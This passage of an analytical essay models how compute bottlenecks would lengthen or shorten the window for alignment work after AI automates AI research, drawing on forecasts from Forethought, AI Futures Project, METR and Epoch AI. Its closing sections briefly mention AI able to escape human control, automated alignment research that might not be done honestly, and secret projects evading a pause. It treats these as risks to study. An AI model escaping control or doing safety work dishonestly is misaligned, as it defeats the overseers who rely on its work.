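The elasticity of substitution does not affect the threshold. However, if it is below 1 and experiment compute is fixed, the effect of each point will eventually shrink and any acceleration will be temporary. The current rise in that effect is not evidence against this, because AI still supplies only part of the labour.

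Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate this effect from spending. If a company minimises its costs, the effect of one capability point on research effort equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much one point improves each of them. They put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would need to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers, and at the low end of the range even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

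If experiments and labour are complements, spending on AI researchers may never reach half the budget, because cheaper AI labour would shift spending towards experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October by Karthik Tadepalli of the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closer to predicting an explosion. Tadepalli separates two ways that AI progress speeds up research. Models become able to do a larger share of research tasks (capability), and the same chips produce more work on the tasks that models can already do (efficiency). An explosion needs returns above 1 on both. Efficiency gains alone eventually fail to sustain one because people hold up the tasks that AI can't do, and capability gains alone eventually fail because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

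To estimate how fast AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli used METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete, which has doubled every four to seven months. This gave returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), while the returns on getting more work from the same chips were only 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happened in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. The biggest unknown was how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly, but it happened 85% of the time in the fifth where efficiency improved fastest.

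The 49% chance of an explosion doesn't account for a compute bottleneck, because the model leaves out experiment compute and training compute. Adding experiments as a fixed input, with a σ of 1 and a compute share of one half, would halve both returns. The central figure for efficiency would fall to about 0.53, and an explosion would need an original value above 2. If the simulated values follow a lognormal distribution, which fits the published interval well, only about 8% exceed 2. The chance of an explosion would then fall to at most about 8%, even without a speed ceiling.

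## How does the disputed value change the window from months to years?

Automated researchers could shorten the alignment window substantially even if they never set off a software intelligence explosion. How much they shorten it depends on the elasticity, how far AI still has to improve before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and how fast companies add chips.

### A worked example

The example below is only an illustration and does not come from any published forecast. It covers the part of the window after AI systems have taken over research, since σ makes little difference before then. Its assumptions are:

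- Catastrophic danger lies five years of software progress beyond automated research, at the pace just before automation.
- Algorithmic efficiency was tripling every year, so danger arrives once it has risen 3^5-fold, or 243-fold.
- λ and β are both 1, so the returns to research (r) are also 1.
- Labour and experiment compute have equal weight (α is a half).
- Cognitive labour becomes unlimited on the day of automation.
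- Experiment compute keeps tripling every year.
- Larger training runs add nothing, so all progress comes from software.

When β is 1, the law of motion becomes dA/dt = θ × F. If A and research effort F both equal 1 just before automation, θ must be ln 3 for efficiency to be tripling yearly. Unlimited labour immediately raises F to the speed ceiling M, and F then grows with compute, so it equals M × 3^t after t years. Adding up the progress gives:

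A = 1 + M × (3^t − 1)

Danger arrives when A reaches 3^5, which happens when:

3^t = (3^5 + M − 1)/M

Without automation, M is 1 and the window is five years. At σ = 0.7, the ceiling is about 5 and the window is about 3.5 years. The window falls to 2.0 years at ρ = −0.2, 1.1 years at ρ = −0.15, and just over two months at ρ = −0.1.

If the company also stopped adding chips on the day of automation, F would stay at M and the time would be:

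t = (3^5 − 1)/(M × ln 3)

This gives about 44 years at σ = 0.7, 7 years at ρ = −0.2, 2 years at ρ = −0.15 and under three months at ρ = −0.1. The first two are longer than the original five years because the company no longer has the growth in compute that sustained its progress. Without automation or any growth in inputs, the same progress would take 220 years.

Assuming unlimited labour makes the weakly complementary cases look much too fast. At ρ = −0.1, the ceiling is 1,024 times the earlier research speed, but a thousandfold increase in labour makes research only 18 times as fast. The table therefore adds a more realistic case, in which labour rises a thousandfold when research is automated and then grows with both algorithmic efficiency and the number of chips.

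| Elasticity | Compute triples yearly, unlimited labour | Compute triples yearly, 1,000 times the labour | Compute fixed, unlimited labour | Compute fixed, 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.7 | 3.5 years | 3.6 years | 44 years | 45 years |
| ρ = −0.2 | 2.0 years | 2.4 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| ρ = −0.15 | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 2 years | 7 years |
| ρ = −0.1 | 2 months | 1.5 years | under 3 months | 3.6 years |
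| σ = 1 | no time at all | 7 months | no time at all | 10 months |

With a thousand times the labour and growing compute, the window is 2.4 years at ρ = −0.2 and 7 months at ρ = 0, the two ends of Davidson's preferred range. Erdil and Barnett's σ of 0.7 gives 3.6 years. In this example, the window shrinks to months only if σ is very close to 1 or above it, or if labour grows by much more than a thousandfold. A millionfold increase in labour would cut the window at ρ = −0.1 from a year and a half to about eight months.

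In the example, when the inputs are strong complements (σ = 0.7), automation cuts the time for the first tenfold gain in efficiency from two years to one. It barely shortens the time for the remaining 24-fold gain, which takes 2.6 years instead of 2.9. The extra labour brings forward a limited amount of progress, after which research can speed up only as fast as the company adds chips.

Over a long distance, the ceiling M limits the time automation can save to log M / log 3 years. That is 1.5 years at σ = 0.7, 3.2 years at ρ = −0.2 and 6.3 years at ρ = −0.1. The last figure is more than the whole distance in the example, which is why unlimited labour almost eliminates the window in that case.

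### How far away is the danger?

Nobody knows whether five years is the right distance, so the next table varies it, with labour still increasing a thousandfold and compute still tripling every year.

| Elasticity | Danger 2 years away | 5 years away | 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.7 | 11 months | 3.6 years | 8.5 years |
| ρ = −0.2 | 5 months | 2.4 years | 7.0 years |
| ρ = −0.1 | 3 months | 1.5 years | 5.3 years |
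| σ = 1 | 6 weeks | 7 months | 2.5 years |

Moving the danger from two years away to ten lengthens the window by a factor of 9 to 23, depending on the elasticity, σ. Raising σ from 0.7 to 1 shortens the window by a factor of 3 to 8. So someone who is confident of a strong bottleneck but thinks danger is close should expect less time than someone who expects almost no bottleneck but thinks danger is far off.

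The returns to research matter too, though less than the distance. Suppose danger is again a 243-fold gain away and efficiency is tripling yearly at the moment of automation. If r is 0.75 instead of 1, the window lengthens from 3.6 to 5.0 years at σ = 0.7, and from 7 months to 1.4 years at σ = 1. If r is 1.5, the windows shorten to 2.3 years and about 3 months. A higher r speeds up progress most when labour can easily replace compute, because the company can then turn each gain in efficiency into more research.

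The shortest of these windows are unrealistic because they leave no time for training new models. In the example, all the AI labour also arrives at once. If AI takes over research gradually, part of the burst will come before full automation, when AI systems may be less useful for alignment work.

### A forecast with fixed compute

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, is the fullest published simulation of what follows automation. They hold experiment compute fixed and set σ at 1. In their model, automation multiplies cognitive labour 900-fold, the same increase that Forethought's five interviewees considered. They give about a 60% chance that software alone would then produce at least three years of AI progress within a year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce at least ten. The chances of the same amounts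 of progress within four months are about 40% and 10%.

A year of AI progress here includes the contribution of new chips, which they take to be half of the total. Three years of AI progress therefore equals six years of software progress, slightly more than the distance in the worked example. By their estimate, a danger five years of software progress away would more likely than not arrive within a year of full automation.

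They reach these odds by drawing values from wide ranges for four quantities:

- **The initial speed-up of software progress:** 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to cognitive labour when compute is fixed:** 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates when this is above 1.
- **The room left for improvement:** 6 to 16 years of AI progress before software reaches its physical limits.
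- **The gain from extra labour working in parallel:** doubling the labour raises the pace of progress by 0.15 to 0.6 doublings, with a median of 0.3.

With every quantity at its median, five years of software progress takes roughly seven or eight months.

The elasticity, σ, enters this forecast in two places. The estimate of the initial speed-up comes partly from surveys and partly from a formula with σ = 1, which gives a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious, and the bottom of their range allows for a strong bottleneck. However, if σ were 0.7 with equal weights, the speed-up could not exceed 5, which is below their median.

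σ also affects the returns to labour. In the model, these stay high however much labour there is, until software nears its limits. If σ were below 1, they would start to fall as soon as labour multiplied.

One step in Davidson and Houlden's estimate of those returns is also generous. They begin with 1.4, from a study of computer vision, and raise it to about 4 because better algorithms make AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. They then lower it to 3 because compute would stop growing. But if σ is 1, the weights are equal, and compute had been growing at least as fast as labour, this last step should cut the figure by at least half, to 2 or less. Repeating their remaining adjustments from 2 instead of 3 gives a median of about 0.8, so progress would slow after the initial burst. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most, and that companies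 could not run more of these in the past even as they bought more chips.

They tested two variations. The first required a company to shorten its training runs as progress accelerated, and it barely changed the results. In the second, AI took over research gradually while compute grew for five years. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 17% to 32%, but they suspect the increase came mostly from also assuming higher returns and more room for improvement.

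### Forecasts in which compute keeps growing

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the more detailed model that the forecasters behind AI 2027 now use. In it, compute supply grows, but more slowly than the forecasters once assumed. Coding labour and experiment compute are mild complements, with a median ρ of about −0.155, and together they determine how many experiments the company completes. The model then multiplies that number by "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

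Because of this multiplication, the ceiling doesn't limit gains from taste. If a company's AI systems get twice as much from every experiment, its research effort doubles, whatever the value of σ. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress accelerates without any extra coding or compute. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, and it occurs in 38% of simulations that use forecaster Eli Lifland's settings. But in his median case, each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20% longer than the last.

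Suppose the worked example also included taste, so that every doubling of algorithmic efficiency made AI systems 41% better at getting results from experiments. At σ = 0.7, the window would fall from 3.6 years to 1.8, the same reduction as raising ρ from −0.43 to about −0.15. Erdil and Lifland could therefore agree about σ and still disagree about the length of the window if they disagreed about taste.

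With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thought companies with abundant labour would move to research that needs less compute, which the model cannot represent because its weights on labour and compute are fixed.

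These periods start earlier than the one in the worked example, because AI that can do all the coding may still have worse research taste than people. They also end at superintelligence, which may come well after the first system capable of catastrophe.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the latest version of the forecasts. The forecasting model now simulates the leading company's training runs, because a better algorithm is of little use until the company has trained a model with it. This made the takeoff somewhat slower, but Lifland also made a change with the opposite effect, raising his estimate of how fast AI taste improves because of a forthcoming evaluation. To account for bottlenecks the forecasting model may have missed, his colleague Brendan Halstead set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

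Between April and December 2025, the project's median date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. The project attributes about one of those years to adding experiment compute to the model, and two to smaller speed-ups from partly automated research.

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which METR published in February 2026, shows 40 runs of its model. In most of them, AI does 99% of AI research by the early to mid-2030s. Software then improves very fast but slower than exponentially, a large burst without an explosion, as in the worked example.

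### Forecasts in which labour hardly counts

At the other extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Extra labour adds nothing in the paper's main model, which therefore rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. The paper uses this model to forecast the length of software task that AI can complete, which METR measures by the time a person would need. Because compute and task length both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of task length.

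They then applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

These delays apply to the later stage of a strong bottleneck, when labour is abundant and compute limits progress, and leave out the initial burst. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model with σ = 1, and halving compute growth then slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff grow only 1.6-fold a year. A thousandfold jump in AI labour would make a much larger difference. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until a software-only singularity begins, if one does.

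Erdil and Besiroglu have held the longest timelines in this debate. On Patel's podcast in 2025, they argued that artificial general intelligence was still about 30 years away. That forecast is mostly about when AI will be able to automate research at all, and it would delay the main part of the alignment window without necessarily lengthening it. Someone could accept this forecast and still expect a takeoff of months once automation came. Erdil also doubts that there will be a software explosion, which is a separate claim, and the elasticity matters mainly to that one.

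| Forecast | Experiment compute | Role of labour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Fixed | σ = 1 | About 60% chance of at least 3 years' progress in 1 year |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's view | Grows | ρ about −0.155, multiplied by taste | 60% chance of under 3 years from automated coding to superintelligence |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Grows, then slows after 2028 | None in the main model | AI completes month-long tasks 4 to 7 years late |

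The first two forecasts use similar elasticities, so their disagreement must come mostly from other sources. AI Futures Project attributes its smaller chance of a fast takeoff mainly to a new way of estimating how AI feeds back on research, through taste. It also gives less weight to very slow takeoffs than its earlier model did, because compute keeps growing. Compute growth has a large effect in the worked example too. At σ = 0.7, the window shrinks from 45 years to 3.6 if compute triples each year instead of staying fixed, a much bigger change than any plausible difference in σ makes when compute is growing.

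When chips are fixed, the effect of better algorithms on experiments can matter as much as σ. Davidson argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If so, effective experiment compute grows even if a company buys no chips. Suppose doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles both the number of useful experiments and the number of AI researchers. Past research inputs must then have grown faster than the chip count suggests, so r must be about two-thirds instead of 1 to fit the same history of progress. Even with this lower r, the fixed-compute window at σ = 0.7 falls from 45 years to about 6. At σ = 1 it stays at 10 months, because the extra experiments and the lower returns cancel out.

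If near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, the effect is reversed. The fixed-compute windows could then apply even to a company that was buying chips very quickly, if it enlarged its training runs to match. The company could avoid this by keeping its training runs the same size for a while, but it would give up the gains from larger ones.

### How fast is the supply of compute growing?

If labour and compute are strong complements, the window depends heavily on how many chips companies can get. The table repeats the worked example with a thousandfold increase in labour and different compute growth rates, starting on the day of automation.

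| Yearly growth in compute | σ = 0.7 | ρ = −0.2 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 years | 11 years | 10 months |
| 1.25-fold | 11 years | 5.7 years | 9 months |
| 2-fold | 5.0 years | 3.1 years | 8 months |
| 3-fold | 3.6 years | 2.4 years | 7 months |
| 4-fold | 3.0 years | 2.0 years | 7 months |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 6 months |

Growth in compute hardly matters at σ = 1, because the company reaches danger before it can install many new chips. At σ = 0.7, compute growth matters more than any other factor in the example except the distance to danger.

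Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when demand for Nvidia's H100 surged after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

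The leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the world supply because they have been taking a larger share of it. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip industry's output.

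Several forecasts predict that this industry will slow down. In a compute forecast for the Europe 2031 scenario, which builds on the one for AI 2027, growth in world AI compute falls to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, from about 2.2-fold now and 3.4-fold in the past. The main reason is the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* attributes the slowdown to the years that companies need to build large data centres and chip plants, whereas they could once rent the chips they needed.

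Money may also run short. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that investors cannot fund the present pace of growth past about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it would take until about 2050 to repeat this decade's increase in the compute used for initial training.

The date of automation therefore affects how much σ matters. If AI systems take over research in 2027 or 2028, their developers' compute may still be tripling or quadrupling each year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that full automation of coding would come in mid-2027 if AI kept progressing at 75% of the pace in AI 2027. If full automation comes in 2032, as METR's simpler model suggests, compute might be growing only 1.25-fold a year. The window at σ = 0.7 would then be about 11 years instead of three or four.

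Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, suggests instead that a later takeoff might be extremely fast. Companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, he argues, and the first methods to reach the necessary level of ability would probably use compute inefficiently, leaving easy gains for AI researchers to find. The worked example leaves out the second effect because it assumes the same returns to research whenever automation happens.

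### Could AI loosen its own bottleneck?

The longest window estimates assume that AI good enough to do all AI research does not affect the supply of chips. The quickest effect would come through revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May, according to You. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

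A company can use its revenue to outbid others for existing chips much sooner than it can use it to get more chips made. In You's view, demand from OpenAI and Anthropic probably explains much of this year's roughly 30% rise in the hourly price of renting a graphics chip. Having more customers also creates competition for chips within a company. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so every chip a company uses for experiments is one it cannot use to serve paying customers.

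A company that thought it was close to a decisive breakthrough might accept that loss. If it tripled its experiment compute at once by taking chips from other uses, and compute then kept tripling each year, the window at σ = 0.7 would shrink from 3.6 years to 2.6. But it could do this only once, and it would have to keep enough chips for its automated researchers.

Faster growth in the world's supply would need much more investment. Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. Once the top companies have run out of chips to take from others, You calculates, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if this spending more than doubled every year, even with chips steadily providing more computing power per dollar. That would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute would still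 increase for years as companies added new and better chips, but by a smaller proportion each year.

AI systems could also design better chips and improve the factories that make them. Lifland thinks this would take longer than software research but might make a substantial difference within a year. Better designs would get more computing power from each wafer without waiting for new chip plants, although factories would still have to make the chips and data centres install them. Making more lithography machines would take longer, because AI would first have to speed up a long chain of specialised suppliers. Even if all of this raised growth in compute from threefold to tenfold a year, the window in the example would be 2.0 years at σ = 0.7.

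Automated hardware research would have a much larger effect if the window would otherwise last a decade, since there would be time to build new factories. Halstead thinks that accounting for it would make takeoffs of five years or more quite unlikely. The AI Futures model leaves it out, so for each simulation he randomly chose a cap on the takeoff's length of two years, five years, ten years or none.

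## Would a longer window help if alignment research is short of compute too?

Most people who expect compute to hold back automated researchers are not arguing about safety. Erdil and Barnett were writing about where AI will create economic value, and the Inference Magazine essay was about economic growth. Mainly, it is people worried about an intelligence explosion who connect the bottleneck to alignment. In his Forethought note, Davidson warns that an explosion could take AI from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years, which by default would leave society no time to prepare. He considers the compute bottleneck the best objection to that forecast, so if the objection is right, there should be more time.

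Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that the amount of time available remains important even if AI systems carry out the bulk of alignment research, or all of it. But alignment researchers also run experiments, so a shortage of compute could slow them down too.

### If the bottleneck slows both kinds of research

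In the worked example of the window, danger arrives once a company has done 220 years' worth of capability research, measured at its pace just before automation. This total is the same at every value of σ, but the company takes several years to reach it if σ is low and only months if σ is high. If automation speeds up alignment research by the same factor as capability research, the company will also have done 220 years' worth of alignment research by then, whether the window is long or short.

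A strong bottleneck therefore changes the balance only if alignment research and capability research differ in how much they depend on compute. Suppose σ is 0.7 for both and capability research has a compute share of 0.5. The ceiling formula, M = α^(1/ρ), then gives three cases:

- **Equally dependent on compute.** With a compute share of 0.5, alignment research has the same ceiling as capability research, about 5 times its earlier speed.
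- **Less dependent.** Theory, interpretability work on small models and the design of evaluations need little compute. With a share of 0.2, the ceiling is 43.
- **More dependent.** Some work has to use the strongest models. With a share of 0.8, the ceiling is only 1.7.

These ceilings assume unlimited labour. The table shows what happens if labour increases a thousandfold in both kinds of research while the compute for each stays fixed. The last two columns give the speed-up of alignment research divided by the speed-up of capability research.

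| Compute share of alignment work | Speed-up at σ = 0.7 | Speed-up at σ = 1 | Relative to capability research, σ = 0.7 | Relative to capability research, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 223 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 251 | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

Alignment work that needs less compute gains more from automation, whether the elasticity σ is 0.7 or 1. The compute bottleneck helps alignment work that is pure thought, because it slows capability research but not that work. However, alignment work with a compute share of 0.2 does slightly worse relative to capability research when σ is 0.7 than when σ is 1.

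Alignment work with a compute share of 0.8 does almost three times better under the strong bottleneck, even though automation hardly speeds it up. Such work depends mostly on how long the chips can run, so it benefits from a longer window. The objection that the bottleneck slows both kinds of research is therefore strongest when both need similar amounts of compute, and much weaker when the alignment work is pure theory or consists mainly of large experiments.

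This comparison assumes that σ is the same for both kinds of research, and the compute shares for alignment are invented.

### How much compute does alignment research use?

Some recent automated alignment projects have used very little compute. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026; an early version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*) describes AI agents that fix known faults in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Testing each method took about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

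People had proposed ideas for seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say the bottleneck in this kind of work is human researchers' time, not compute.

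In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which resembles the problem of people supervising AI smarter than themselves. They measured how much a method closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents closed 97% within five days, at a total cost of about $18,000. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure roughly every fifteen seconds, judging by the third-quarter figure in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

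These projects show that useful alignment research can take little compute, but both teams used small models and chose problems with clear scores. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but they also warn that ideas found on small models may fail on large ones. Some approaches failed in their experiments because the small models weren't capable enough, and might have worked on larger ones. The dispute over near-frontier experiments therefore applies to alignment research too.

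A third result is more encouraging, because it shows that at least some alignment experiments on a leading model can be quick. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the scores cover only the ten faults in the study.

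Other alignment work could need enormous amounts of compute. Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote in 2024 that finding all the features, or internal representations of concepts, in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did. Checking whether a fix lasts may also take a lot of compute. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* did not test whether its improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies now use heavily.

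Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to require longer experiments, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. As one remedy, they suggest training AI systems to predict which experiments will succeed. Davidson hopes that abundant thinking will save compute in capability research in much the same way, so the remedy would not obviously favour alignment.

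The work that needs the least compute may also be the hardest to check. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates empirical alignment research, which people can test with experiments, from conceptual research, which they can judge only by thinking about it. People have evaluated empirical research fairly well in the past, and conceptual research much less well. Mathematics is an exception, because people can check a proof without running an experiment.

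A thousandfold increase in conceptual research could therefore produce many arguments that nobody can reliably assess. Carlsmith thinks automated empirical research could help by testing ways of using AI to evaluate other AIs' work. If so, companies would need experiments before they could trust much of the research that uses hardly any compute.

### What share do companies give it?

No AI company publishes how much of its compute goes to alignment research. The best-known commitment is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to this. According to one source, OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the 20%, so the team did not know whether the compute would be spread evenly over the four years or come mostly in the last. A later New Yorker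 investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to a summary by daily.dev (*Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*).

Staff numbers suggest a similar imbalance. In the March 2026 column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson wrote, based on a rough estimate, that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they divide their compute and whether automation speeds up safety research as much as capability research. They suggest that governments could collect the compute figures confidentially.

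Even a small share of compute can be plenty for small experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. One per cent of that, 17,000 chips, could handle about ten times as many half-hour training runs at the same time as Chen and colleagues carried out in their whole main study. But repeating GPT-4.5's final training run on those chips would take about seven months, even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate.

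If compute is a strong bottleneck, how a company divides its chips is especially important. Suppose automation has multiplied labour a thousandfold in both alignment and capability research, and the company then raises alignment's share of experiment compute from 1% to 10%. If σ is 0.7 and both kinds of research have a compute share of one half, alignment research speeds up about eightfold, while capability research slows by about 9%. If σ is 1, alignment research speeds up only about threefold. Assigning many more AI researchers to alignment without giving them more chips would gain the company little if σ is 0.7.

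### What does calendar time provide?

Some parts of making AI safe, such as human review, take time however much compute is available. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps people assess whether the next is safe. Reviewers then have to judge what the tests imply about a system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. They also have to notice when many separate results share the same flaw, which is likely if copies of one AI system produced them all.

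A strong compute bottleneck would give reviewers more time to consider each result. If labour increases a thousandfold, compute's share is one half, and the number of results grows in proportion to the speed of research, reviewers would have about seven times as long for each result at σ = 0.7 as at σ = 1.

However, reviewers with more time to read may still miss mistakes. In most sciences, researchers eventually find errors by building on earlier work and running new tests. For example, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 overturned the idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because developers may learn that an assessment was wrong only after deploying a dangerous system. A longer window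 allows more checks on weaker systems, but people would still have to predict how a stronger one will behave.

Some experiments would take just as long with more chips. If researchers need to watch an AI system work on a project for a month, they can run many copies at once, but they have to wait a month before using the results to design a better test. In the worked example, they could complete about seven rounds of testing in the seven-month window at σ = 1, and more than forty in the 3.6-year window at σ = 0.7.

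Laws and institutions also take time to develop. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that societies already need years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and that faster progress could lead to hasty or unenforceable rules. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the main obstacle to alignment research is a lack of institutional capacity rather than intelligence. It therefore rejects the idea that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months once AI is capable enough. If that is right, companies and governments would have to use a longer window to build that capacity, and they could start before the window opens.

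Carlsmith describes one institution that might take years to create. A company would submit evidence of safety to a neutral body before taking the next risky step in development, and the body could refuse permission. Governments already regulate aircraft and nuclear power in similar ways. An international version would be much harder, because rival countries would have to reveal sensitive methods to inspectors they might not trust.

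A compute bottleneck would also make such rules easier to enforce. Governments can track data centres and chip factories far more easily than they can track ideas. Carlsmith worries that a secret project could keep improving its algorithms during an international pause, but notes that needing a lot of experiment compute makes this harder. Limits on chips provide less protection the more easily labour can replace experiments, although a secret project would still need chips to run its AI researchers.

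### Why might a longer window not make us safer?

Catastrophically dangerous systems might arrive before AI systems do most of the research. In that case, a compute bottleneck would hardly lengthen the window, because how easily labour can substitute for compute (σ) matters little until labour is abundant.

Carlsmith expects that AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. He therefore thinks somebody will probably have such a system for at least some time before humans lose control. But the developer may not have automated all its research by then, and the system may not do the work honestly.

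A longer window also means living longer with systems that are already risky. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems during the window have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 0.6% over seven months and 3.5% over 3.6 years. The longer window is safer overall only if the extra time lowers the risk from the more powerful systems that follow by more than about three percentage points.

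The yearly risk might also rise as more organisations acquire such systems. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present systems in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Over a window of several years, governments might have to deal with many developers instead of a few. The risk does not have to rise, though, because defences could improve over the same period.

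A compute bottleneck also differs from a decision to slow down. A company that pauses capability research can use the chips for alignment, but a company short of compute may still use nearly all of it to make its systems more capable. A pause can continue until the evidence of safety is good enough, whereas a bottleneck ends when the company gets more chips or learns to do without them.

Carlsmith estimates how much safety progress would justify a deliberate delay under ideal conditions. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give to future generations. He thinks alignment research could easily achieve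 this for at least a few years. If the AI systems already in use added a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, each year of delay would have to reduce the later risk by about one percentage point more.
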